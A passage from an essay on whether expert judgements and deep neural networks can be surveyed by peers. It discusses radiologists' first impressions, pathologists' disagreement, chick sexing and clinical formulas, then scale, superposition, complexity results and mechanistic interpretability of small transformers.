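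In the first experiment, the radiologists did no better than chance at locating the abnormality. The abnormal region took up 18% of the breast on average, and 21% of their clicks fell inside it. They could still tell abnormal cases from normal ones at above-chance rates when they saw only the other breast of a woman with cancer, or a small patch of tissue that did not include the tumour.

The best guess is that the radiologists were responding to some statistical property of the texture, spread across the breast, which radiologists learn to detect but can't name. Removing the fine detail from the images cut d′ from 1.06 to 0.26, whereas removing the coarse detail made no significant difference. The radiologists were not mainly responding to a difference between the two breasts, because the effect persisted when each pair of images came from two different women. Breast density didn't seem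 to explain the effect either, since other radiologists' density ratings had almost no correlation with the ratings of abnormality.

Later studies support the effect but show that it is weak. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, found the effect in earlier mammograms that radiologists had reported as normal, from women who later turned out to have cancer. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, again found that radiologists performed above chance on a weak signal, with no consistent difference between half a second and unlimited viewing. So looking longer does not reliably improve the hunch, much less give the radiologist a reason to pass on to a colleague.

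Colleagues are also a poor check on one another's hunches. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists gave their impressions of the same images on two occasions, seeing each image for half a second. Agreement was scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.75 counts as good. When each radiologist's first impressions were compared with their second, none reached 0.75 and only 13 reached 0.6. Agreement between different radiologists was 0.31.

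A computer may recover more of a radiologist's first impression than a colleague can. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* gives evidence that measurements of a whole image can predict that impression, which is a start on reconstructing it. But a colleague who learned which measurements matter might still be unable to see them in the image. Reconstructing first impressions may be worthwhile, because *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* presents evidence that they contain information about cancer that detailed inspection misses.

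In ordinary practice, a radiologist goes on to look for a specific abnormality. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a 41-year-old woman whose mammogram showed a slight tissue distortion in only one of the two standard views. One reader did not report it. The second did and recalled her, and a biopsy found cancer. The second reader could point to the distortion, and the first could look again and see it.

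### Pathologists who disagree

If experts' reasons are open to their peers, one might expect peers with the same evidence to reach the same conclusion. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, tested this with 115 pathologists from eight American states. Each read 60 biopsies from a set of 240, with one slide per biopsy. The researchers compared their 6,900 diagnoses with those of three leading specialists, who had read every slide separately and then met to settle their differences.

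The pathologists matched the specialists 75.3% of the time. The rate was 96% for invasive cancer, 87% for harmless tissue and 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. It was only 48% for atypia, an overgrowth of unusual cells that raises the risk of later cancer. Before they met, the three specialists had all agreed on 75% of the biopsies.

Disagreement between pathologists doesn't show that their reasons are hidden. Two pathologists can see the same cells, cite the same features and still draw the line in different places, because tissue varies continuously from harmless to malignant and the categories divide that range. In *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ among an international group*, nine breast pathologists graded 425 slides, and some tended to give lower grades and others higher ones, which looks like a difference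 in where they draw the line. Pathologists also disagree with themselves. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a study in which pathologists reread biopsies they had diagnosed six months before. They repeated their diagnosis in 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of cases of atypia. The study designs differ, but a pathologist seems to agree with their own earlier reading of atypia about as often as with a panel of specialists.

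Pathologists can also show each other their reasons. In *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation*, three experts marked the parts of each of 240 slides that supported their diagnosis, then met and agreed on 428 such regions. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 British and Irish specialists reviewed ten biopsies on which local groups had failed to agree, and met twice to go through the cases again.

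Meetings of this kind produce agreement, but that may be because one specialist defers to another. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence that their panel's categories predict patient outcomes better than the other pathologists' categories. With atypia, peers can examine one another's reasons fairly easily, but it is unclear how well they can judge whether those reasons are sound. Pathologists probably do somewhat better in everyday practice than the study suggests, because the researchers included extra difficult cases and did not let them order more slides or ask for a second opinion.

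### Cues that experts could not state

Philosophers and psychologists call a skill tacit when people can use it but can't put it into words. A standard example is sorting day-old chicks by sex. Professionals look at each chick's genital opening for about half a second and sort up to 1,000 an hour, with over 98% accuracy. According to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), the sorters claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide.

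In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), two psychologists who could not sex chicks themselves, worked out much of how an expert does it. Biederman had looked on and off for almost twenty years at a published set of 18 photographs without seeing how the males differed from the females. He and Shiffrar then asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, to circle the important part of each picture. Within the circles, they noticed that a bump the size of a pinhead bulges outwards in males and is flat, hollow or pointed in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch.

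They then tested the cue on novices, who first sorted the 18 photographs with 60.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. After about a minute with a sheet explaining where to look and what shape to look for, they reached 84%. Another 16 novices, who tried twice without the sheet, went from 59% to 54%. Five professionals with an average of 24 years' experience scored 72% on the same pictures. The correlation between the novices' and the professionals' accuracy on each picture rose from 0.21 before the novices read the sheet to 0.82 afterwards, so the novices now tended to get the same pictures wrong as the professionals. This is better evidence that the professionals use the cue than their own agreement with the sketch, because if they used something else, novices following the cue would have no particular reason to make the same mistakes.

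After a minute's instruction, the novices were still not chick sexers. They judged photographs of mostly rare and difficult types, whereas a professional with a live chick can press on the bump to bring out its shape. Professionals also said they spent years learning types, and one had heard there were over 1,000 for each sex. The instruction conveyed the main reason for the professionals' judgements, but probably not everything that takes them from 95% accuracy to 99%.

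In 1993 Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter reported a similar attempt with nurses in neonatal intensive care. Experienced nurses could sometimes tell that a premature baby was developing an infection before laboratory tests confirmed it, and they usually attributed this to intuition. The researchers used the critical decision method, in which an interviewer asks an expert to recount a real incident, then goes back through it asking what the expert noticed at each point. They found that the nurses had been responding to particular signs in the babies, some of which were missing from the medical literature of the time.

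Miletello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, used the same method at three hospitals. The study compared 14 nurses whose managers had nominated them as experts in assessing patients with five less experienced nurses. The experts averaged ten years in neonatal intensive care, and the others averaged two. Such a comparison is useful because a sign that beginners also mention cannot explain what the experts do better. A later review, *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, found eight studies of nurses that used the method, five of which examined the cues and factors that nurses use.

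Nisbett and Wilson's findings are a reason for caution about all these interviews. A nurse recalling an incident may name signs that would plausibly have alerted her rather than the ones that did. Researchers can still check whether babies with those signs are more likely to have an infection. If they are, other nurses can use the signs, even if something else alerted the nurse who was interviewed.

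Peers can also set aside the expert's explanations and work only from the decisions. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, based on 11 scores from a personality test. For each clinician, he calculated the weighted sum of the scores that best reproduced the clinician's ratings, without using the patients' real diagnoses. When he compared the clinicians and the formulas with those diagnoses, 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the clinicians.

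It seems odd that an imitation should beat the original. Goldberg's explanation uses two equations:

$$r_{\text{formula}} = G R_e$$

$$r_{\text{clinician}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

R_e measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnosis, and R_s how well a weighted sum predicts the clinician's ratings. G is the correlation between the predictions of these two sums. C measures what the clinician gets right in ways that no weighted sum could capture. For the typical clinician, G was 0.68, R_e 0.46, R_s 0.77 and C 0.08. The formula that predicts this clinician's ratings therefore has a correlation of 0.31 with the diagnosis. The clinician scores 0.24 for the part of the ratings that follows the formula and about 0.05 for the rest. Clinicians thus lose about 0.07 by departing from their own formula and gain only 0.05 from their subtler insights. Goldberg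 attributes the loss to boredom, tiredness and distraction, which make people judge the same case differently on different days. Like using the formula, averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians removes much of this noise. The averaged ratings scored 0.35, higher than the formula fitted to them.

Goldberg recovered something useful from the clinicians' decisions, but it may not be their reasons. He notes that researchers call such models "paramorphic", meaning that they predict a judgement without necessarily describing how the person arrived at it. The clinicians believed that psychosis showed in the pattern of the scores, which a weighted sum ignores. Many different weighted sums also give similar answers. Later researchers found that even random weights could beat clinicians, provided each had the right sign, and *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* discusses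 a case in which equal weights helped to choose a bullet for the Denver police. So a formula's fit to a clinician's decisions is only weak evidence that the clinician weighs the scores that way. The chick-sexing study gives stronger evidence about the experts' reasons because it tested one cue and compared the mistakes.

### When the expert is a group

Some expert conclusions rest on more reasoning than any single expert is likely to check. Finite simple groups are the basic building blocks in the mathematics of symmetry, somewhat as prime numbers are in arithmetic. Mathematicians have classified them, proving that each belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The original proof runs to more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles by about 100 mathematicians. Probably nobody has checked all of it, but each article had an author and readers who could follow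 it.

In the early 1980s Daniel Gorenstein, who had led much of the work on classifying the finite simple groups, announced that the proof was complete. Other specialists knew that the part on quasithin groups depended on a long manuscript that its author had never finished, and those who could follow that part could identify exactly what was missing. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with about 1,200 pages of new argument. But for about twenty years, mathematicians in other fields had relied on the theorem, many without knowing about the gap. Specialists have also worried that those who understand the proof will die before enough younger mathematicians learn it, which is one motive for a project to write a shorter version. Even if that happened, the proof would not be essentially opaque, because people could learn to read it again.

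Experimental physics divides the work similarly, on an even larger scale. A 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson had more than 5,000 authors, from two collaborations with separate detectors. In 2011 OPERA, an experiment in Italy, reported that neutrinos from a laboratory near Geneva had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. After months of checking the timing system, the physicists traced most of the discrepancy to a poorly connected fibre-optic cable. Hardly anyone in such a collaboration could assess both the cable and the statistics. The group found the error because some members understood the cable and others knew how a delay there would affect the result.

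In both mathematics and physics, the opacity of each part of the work is individual as long as somebody can follow that part. Physicists now use trained networks for some of the analysis, and there may be nobody who can follow those parts.

### Reasons and nerve cells

None of these studies recovered the process in an expert's brain. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells and about 100 trillion connections between them. Examining one connection a second would take about three million years and would reveal only the wiring, not what the cells did when the radiologist looked at the film. No instrument can record the activity of every cell in a living brain, and most of that activity leaves no lasting record. Experts cannot observe the process in their own brains either. Nisbett and Wilson think it would be absurd to ask people how much they relied on converging lines when judging distance.

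If surveying a judgement meant following all this activity, every expert judgement would be essentially opaque, like a large network's output. Peers can survey an expert's reasoning only in the sense of recovering the reasons, which they often have to reconstruct without much help from the expert.

By this standard, many expert judgements are individually opaque, including a diagnosis of invasive cancer from a biopsy, a report of a visible distortion on a mammogram, and a step in a proof. In each case a peer can look at the same thing and judge whether it supports the conclusion, even if the expert is wrong about what prompted it. Chick sexing is also individually opaque, and presumably was before 1987, when no one had yet published a test of the cue. A judgement is therefore not essentially opaque just because nobody has yet stated the reasons for it. The nurses' judgements are individually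 opaque to the extent that the signs they described do predict infection.

It is more doubtful that peers can recover what lies behind the half-second hunch. Researchers have a rough idea of what that is, but a colleague can't yet look at a mammogram and confirm that it is there. Diagnoses of atypia are also doubtful, because pathologists can follow one another's reasons and still have no good way to tell who is right. When tiredness caused Goldberg's clinicians to rate a patient differently, there may have been no reasoning behind the change for peers to recover.

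When experts make decisions about people, the reasons on file may be clear and sound but not the ones that led to the decision. For example, a loan officer may refuse an applicant because of the applicant's neighbourhood, notice the applicant's debts only afterwards, and sincerely believe that the debts were the reason. A colleague who reviews the file can establish that the debts were a good reason for the refusal, but usually not that they were the officer's reason.

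## Why might no human be able to survey a deep network?

A colleague can often recover a radiologist's reasons without knowing anything about the radiologist's nerve cells. So showing that nobody could follow all of a deep network's arithmetic doesn't establish that the network is essentially opaque. Several arguments for essential opacity rely on more than this, and some are more successful than others.

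### Too many numbers

The simplest argument is about scale. Reading the parameters of a language model that has 70 billion of them, at one a second and without sleep, would take

$$\frac{70{,}000{,}000{,}000}{60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365} \approx 2{,}200 \text{ years.}$$

No one person can do that, but about 10,000 clerks working office hours could finish in a year. Following what the model does with the parameters would take far longer. A model of the simplest design uses nearly every parameter once for each word or piece of a word it produces, so an answer of 500 pieces takes about 35 trillion multiplications. If the clerks each did one multiplication a second, they would need almost 500 years to check that answer.

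Humphreys attributed opacity partly to the speed of computers. Creel objects in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that people can study even a very fast calculation afterwards, from its log. However, going through the log of a long program could take more than a lifetime. Creel adds that tracing the path from one input to one output does not make the whole program transparent. If each pixel of a 224-by-224 X-ray image can have 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images has more than 120,000 digits, and tracing one calculation covers only one of those images.

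Someone who read every weight in a deep network would learn nothing about the reasons for its outputs. They might know that the weight between two units in the twelfth layer is −0.03, but a weight means nothing apart from the other weights. Even its place in the file is arbitrary. Developers could reorder the ten units of a small layer in about 3.6 million ways, moving each unit's connections with it, and every resulting file would compute the same thing.

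Creel's account of what is missing distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- Functional (or algorithmic) transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn its inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. For example, cosmic rays can corrupt the data of a telescope carried by a balloon, and nobody could discover this by reading the code.

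People can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others. The X-ray network's developers can examine its code and its runs, but they lack functional transparency where it matters most, because they don't know the algorithm the network learned. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider worried about the same problem in using deep networks to decide which collisions to keep. Of the 600 million collisions the detector records each second, the physicists keep about 100, and they would not have been able to reconstruct why the network discarded the rest.

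The scale argument therefore shows that no human can survey a large network's process, but it doesn't rule out finding the learned algorithm in some other way.

### How a network learned and what it learned

Boge, whose distinction Greif borrowed, separates two things people may not know about a trained network. The first is how it learned, meaning how training changed its parameters in response to the data. Boge thinks this is much like the opacity of a complicated simulation, and that scientists can often understand their subject without knowing how the network learned. The second is what the network learned, meaning which features of the data drive its predictions. Boge considers this kind of opacity peculiar to deep learning. The equations of a climate simulation express its makers' ideas, but people who train a network start with data, and the network may come to depend on a feature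 none of them had thought of.

Boge's main example comes from particle physics. In 2014 Baldi and colleagues trained networks to pick out simulated collisions of a certain type. Physicists normally help such programs by calculating informative quantities from the raw measurements, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before reaching the detector. Older methods did much worse without these quantities, but the deep networks did almost as well without them as with them. The researchers concluded that the networks were extracting the useful information in these quantities directly from the raw measurements.

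Chang and colleagues later found a way to test what such a network relies on without looking inside it. They reweighted the simulated data so that a chosen quantity no longer distinguished the interesting collisions from the rest. In one case, removing information about mass was enough to destroy the network's performance. In another, they also had to remove a quantity related to the angles at which particles flew out.

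This worked because the physicists already had a list of quantities to try. Boge worries that in a genuine discovery, a network might pick out traces of an unknown particle by a feature for which physics has no concept. Its reasoning would then be opaque to every living physicist. The opacity would still not be essential, because scientists acquire new concepts, though this can take time. Michael Faraday's idea of magnetic lines of force, for example, took about two decades to develop fully.

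### Five suspects

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, asks which properties make networks opaque. He calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does, and training-opaque if they cannot say how its parameters came from its training data. A doctor can explain a cancer diagnosis in two corresponding ways, by pointing to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour or by saying that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer.

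Søgaard tests five properties suspected of making models opaque. He adds each one separately to a model that everyone finds transparent, such as a small decision tree (a set of nested if-then rules), and checks whether the model becomes opaque.

| Suspected source | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? | Søgaard's grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No | Nobody can take in a tree with a million rules, but each parameter may still be easy to derive from the data. |
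| Continuity (quantities that vary smoothly) | No | No | A rule about height and age is easy to follow. |
| Nonlinearity | No | No | Small decision trees are already nonlinear. |
| Instrumentality (internal quantities with no assigned meaning) | No | No | People cope with compound quantities such as mass, which is volume times density. |
| Incrementality (learning from small batches of examples in turn) | No | Yes, unless the order cannot affect the result | The final parameters may depend on an order that nobody recorded. |

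His example of a nonlinear but transparent model is a tree that sorts toy blocks. It gives 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. No weighted sum can do this. Let r be 1 for red and 0 for blue, let c be 1 for a cylinder and 0 for a box, and suppose that the answer is 1 whenever ar + bc + d is above zero. The two kinds of block that should get 1 require

$$a + b + d > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad d > 0, \quad\text{so}\quad a + b + 2d > 0.$$

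The two kinds that should get 0 require

$$a + d \le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad b + d \le 0, \quad\text{so}\quad a + b + 2d \le 0.$$

Both can't be true. Yet a child could learn the rule, so nonlinearity is not enough to make a model opaque.

The incrementality result supports essential opacity less than it seems to. Even a two-parameter network is training-opaque to someone who doesn't know the order of its training examples. But a developer who kept the order can rerun the training, so this opacity comes from a missing record, not from a limit of the human mind.

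The case against instrumentality is less convincing than the others. Mass has a name and a place in physics, but a unit in the X-ray network may respond to a mixture of textures that has neither. Søgaard answers that such mixtures are hard to grasp only when they combine many inputs, so size is again the cause. He has found no small inference-opaque model in the literature and conjectures that none exist.

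If he is right, a decision tree with a million rules would be just as opaque as a neural network, and the remedy for either would be a much smaller description that is still faithful to the original. Søgaard compares this to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*, where a shorter summary must leave out more. For some networks, developers can delete 19 of every 20 parameters with little loss of performance, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000.

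### Units that do several jobs

A short description is harder to find because many units don't stand for just one thing, such as a ragged edge. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to city names, date formats, programming terms and proper names. A leading explanation is superposition, an idea that Elhage and colleagues developed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In superposition, a layer represents more features (properties of the input) than it has units, so not every feature can have its own unit.

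In the smallest case that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, one unit carries two features. For example, its value could be 1 for an image with a ragged edge, −1 for an image with a metal marker, and 0 for an image with neither. The next layer can recover both features with one unit that keeps only positive values and another that flips the sign and then does the same. The scheme fails only when an image has both features, because 1 and −1 add up to 0, which is also the value for an image with neither.

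If each feature appears independently in 1% of images, both appear together in one image in 10,000. The scheme gets both features wrong in those images, an average of 0.0002 errors per image. If the unit carried only the ragged edge, the network would miss every marker, an average of 0.01 errors per image, 50 times as many. Sharing a unit therefore produces fewer errors when features are rare, and training tends to find arrangements that reduce errors.

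With two units, there is room for three features:

| Features in the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ragged edge | 1 | 0 |
| Calcium deposit | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Metal marker | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

To check for a feature, the next layer multiplies the two units' values by that feature's own pair of numbers, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. For an image with only a calcium deposit, the total is about 1 for calcium and −0.5 for each of the others, so only calcium's total is not replaced with zero. But somebody who looks at unit 1 alone and finds −0.5 cannot tell whether the image shows a calcium deposit or a metal marker, and a doctor would want to know which it is.

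A unit that responds to several features is not proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two units can carry two features without crowding and still each respond to both, if each feature is spread over the two units. Small artificial networks do use superposition, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) notes, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists it as a hypothesis for large language models.

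Because of superposition, a person cannot understand a network by reading it one unit at a time. The features are still recoverable, since the network's later layers have to recover them, and a person who knew the pairs of numbers in the table could do the same. In a real network, researchers have to estimate those numbers, usually without knowing in advance what the features are.

Some features may also be hard to describe once found. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that may have no natural human description, and note that researchers have done little work on concepts that don't match human categories. This comes closer than superposition to a reason for essential opacity. But the lack of a description is weak evidence that people couldn't learn the concept. Chick sexers' main cue had no published description that beginners could use, but once novices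 were given one, they learned the cue in a minute.

### Explanations that are hard to compute

Even if somebody labelled every feature, they would still have to work out which ones decided a given case. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every instance in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of the instance's size, such as n² or n³. NP-hard problems have no such method unless P = NP, which very few computer scientists believe. The known methods for these problems can take exponentially many steps.

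*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary journal that uses a program to reject papers. A rejected author might ask for the smallest change that would have led to acceptance, or for the smallest set of facts about the paper that guaranteed rejection, whatever else was true of it. The researchers worked out how hard such questions are to answer for three kinds of model whose inputs are all yes-or-no facts.

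| Question | Decision trees and similar diagrams | One weighted sum with a threshold | Networks with several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Do these facts settle the decision by themselves? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| How many of the possible papers with these facts get accepted? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

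It can be hard to check whether a few facts guarantee a deep network's output. Suppose a model accepts or rejects papers based on 100 yes-or-no facts, and someone claims that ten of them guarantee rejection. The other 90 facts can be filled in 2⁹⁰ ways, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 39 billion years. If the model is a weighted sum, one try is enough, because you can give each of the other facts the value that most favours acceptance and see whether the paper is still rejected. This shortcut doesn't work for a deep network, because the effect of one fact can depend on all the others.

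These results mostly fit the common opinion that networks are harder to explain than simpler models. Barceló and colleagues also found some support for the view that deeper networks are harder to explain than shallow ones. But one of the questions is hard to answer even for decision trees, the usual example of a transparent model. The researchers do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability.

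*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how hard it is to find circuits inside a network. A circuit is a subset of the network's units, with the connections between them, and it is sufficient for an output if it produces that output on its own. Finding a small sufficient circuit would be a big step towards knowing how the network reached its answer, but a network with 1,000 units has about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible circuits of 20 units. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-hard even for a single input, and harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. The problem remains hard when the network is shallow. It also remains hard when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest size, under all five kinds of approximation that they considered.

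Adolfi and colleagues also found some easier problems. One is to find a sufficient circuit of any size and one unit that the circuit cannot do without. Switching off units one at a time until the output changes is a simple way to do this. The units still on just before the change form the circuit, and the last one switched off is the indispensable unit. For 1,000 units this takes at most 1,000 runs of the network, though the circuit may contain hundreds of units that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular methods for finding circuits succeed largely because they solve this easier problem. That would also explain why the circuits so often match the network on the researchers' test inputs and fail elsewhere.

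### What a worst-case result implies

These results all concern the worst case. They mean that no fast method works for every network, and their proofs rely on networks built for the purpose. A unit that adds two inputs, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative total with zero gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it acts as a logical "and". Such units can form a network that encodes any logic puzzle, so a fast way of answering certain questions about every network would also solve every puzzle quickly.

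Nobody trains a network to encode puzzles, and a hardness result implies nothing about the X-ray network in particular. It means that any fast method must fail on some networks, but it doesn't show which ones or how many. Satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true, is the standard NP-complete problem, yet programs solve many of the cases that come up in practice. Adolfi and colleagues showed that one can translate the search for a circuit that explains a single input into a satisfiability problem, so the same programs might help. This does not hold for the search for circuits that have to work for every input.

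Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have some structure that makes good circuits easy to find, but say the evidence so far is against it. That evidence is mainly the unreliable results of existing methods, which could equally be due to flaws in the methods.

These results also apply to computers, and to any much more intelligent being that had to work in steps, so they don't depend on a limit specific to human minds. They concern ideal explanations, such as the smallest circuit or the smallest set of facts. No patient asks a radiologist for the smallest set of signs that would have settled the diagnosis whatever else was on the film, and no radiologist could supply it. A peer accepts reasons that are good enough, and the results don't show how hard it is to find such reasons in a network.

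### Impossible or only expensive?

If surveying a large network means checking its multiplications, no human can do it in practice. If it means finding and judging the network's reasons, the arguments so far mostly suggest that it would take great effort, not that it is impossible. A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) treats opacity in general as largely pragmatic, a trade-off between the value of an output and the effort of checking how it was produced, but allows that some opacity may go deeper. Barez and colleagues say that current explanations of networks are often incomplete and that the methods scale poorly, though they call these problems "open challenges but not fundamental barriers".

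If the rule that a network learned had no short description, money and effort would not be enough for a human to survey it. Someone could find and name every feature and produce an accurate account that no person could take in. Søgaard notes that some problems have no solution that depends on only a few factors. One can explain a verdict on a short film review by saying that four positive words outweighed two negative ones, but this kind of explanation would not work if thousands of words mattered.

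If any program that did a network's task equally well would need an equally long rule, the opacity belongs to the task as much as to the network. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, reject the idea that opacity is built into certain kinds of model. In their example, a biologist wants to know how mutations lead to a disease. A decision tree and a deep network may both predict the disease, but both are opaque to the biologist because neither gives the mechanism. For scientists who study human vision, however, deep networks can count as more transparent than systems of explicit rules, because they show how something built a little like a brain could see.

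Trying to write a small, readable program that does the job as well as the network can test whether the opacity comes from the network or the task. If someone succeeds, the opacity came from the choice of a network. If nobody can, it may come from the task, though the programmers may also have lacked ingenuity.

A task's rule could be opaque because its parts interact, but not merely because it is long. A telephone directory is too long to remember, but a person can check any entry without looking at the others. Similarly, if a diagnosis depended on 1,000 signs that simply added up, doctors could judge each sign separately and leave the sum to a machine. But if the importance of each sign depended on which others were present, doctors would have to judge the signs in combination. Among 1,000 signs there are about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, more than any team of doctors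 could judge. None of the arguments above shows that reading X-rays is a task of this kind. Radiologists do much of it with signs that they can name and point to, but the half-second hunch about a mammogram may depend on combinations too numerous to judge one by one.

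## How much of a network's reasoning have people recovered?

The most complete account so far of what a trained network learned covers a small network that does only one kind of sum. Accounts of large language models are much less complete.

### A network that adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 50 + 80 makes 17. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but failed on most of the others, as if it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

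By examining the parameters, the researchers worked out how the network was doing this. It turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles and looks for the answer whose angle matches the total. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a by the sine and cosine of wa, and b by the sine and cosine of wb. It then combines them as people do in school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

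$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

With k = 14, adding 1 to a number turns its angle by about 44.6 degrees. Ignoring full turns, 50 is at 70.1 degrees and 80 is at 328.1 degrees, so 50 + 80 is at 38.2 degrees, which is the angle for 17. But the angle for 25 is only about 3 degrees away, so 25 scores 0.998, almost as much as 17. The network avoids this problem by adding up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores about 1.4.

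A sum of five such cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. A formula can fit the outputs without describing how the network computes them, so Nanda and colleagues also tested the explanation by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the network's error. Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the error by 70%, so the rest was apparently noise. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the main layer with short formulas made of sines and cosines, and the network's accuracy did not change.

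The network has more than 200,000 parameters, but anyone who remembers some trigonometry can follow the rule they carry out. Knowing the rule also let the researchers look for it at earlier stages of training. The part of the network that adds took shape between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, while the network's performance on new pairs hardly improved. Someone judging the network by its track record after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it could only memorise.

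A rule found in one network may not hold for another that does the same task. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in a network that generates images, but *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that some networks of a different design add without it. Even careful explanations can be incomplete. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the work to other group operations, which are rules for combining things such as the rotations of a square. According to Barez and colleagues, a second team found that paper's explanation incomplete in 2024 and proposed a different one. In 2025, they add, a third team found gaps in both and offered a broader account that covers them. The later teams could correct the earlier explanations because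 they could follow them, roughly as peers do in mathematics.

### Networks trained to be readable

Language is messier than clock arithmetic, but developers can train a language model to be easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero, so each unit had few connections. The researchers then set 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, and for each task they removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

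One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this has 12 parts and nine connections. One unit responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, a component that carries information from earlier in the text to later, uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the place where the closing mark belongs. The model did the task almost perfectly with only this circuit, and badly with only the rest of the network.

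Another task was to decide whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. The researchers found that the model averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, rather than counting them. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and lead to the wrong answer, and it did. Very long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. The prediction meets Beisbart's test of understanding, which is whether a person can infer how the result would change if something else changed.

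The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think building a leading model this way is infeasible. They also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

Still, sparse networks suggest that some of the opacity of ordinary networks comes from how developers train them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) presents evidence that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models individually, which was not true of the ordinary model used for comparison.

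### Tracing a single answer

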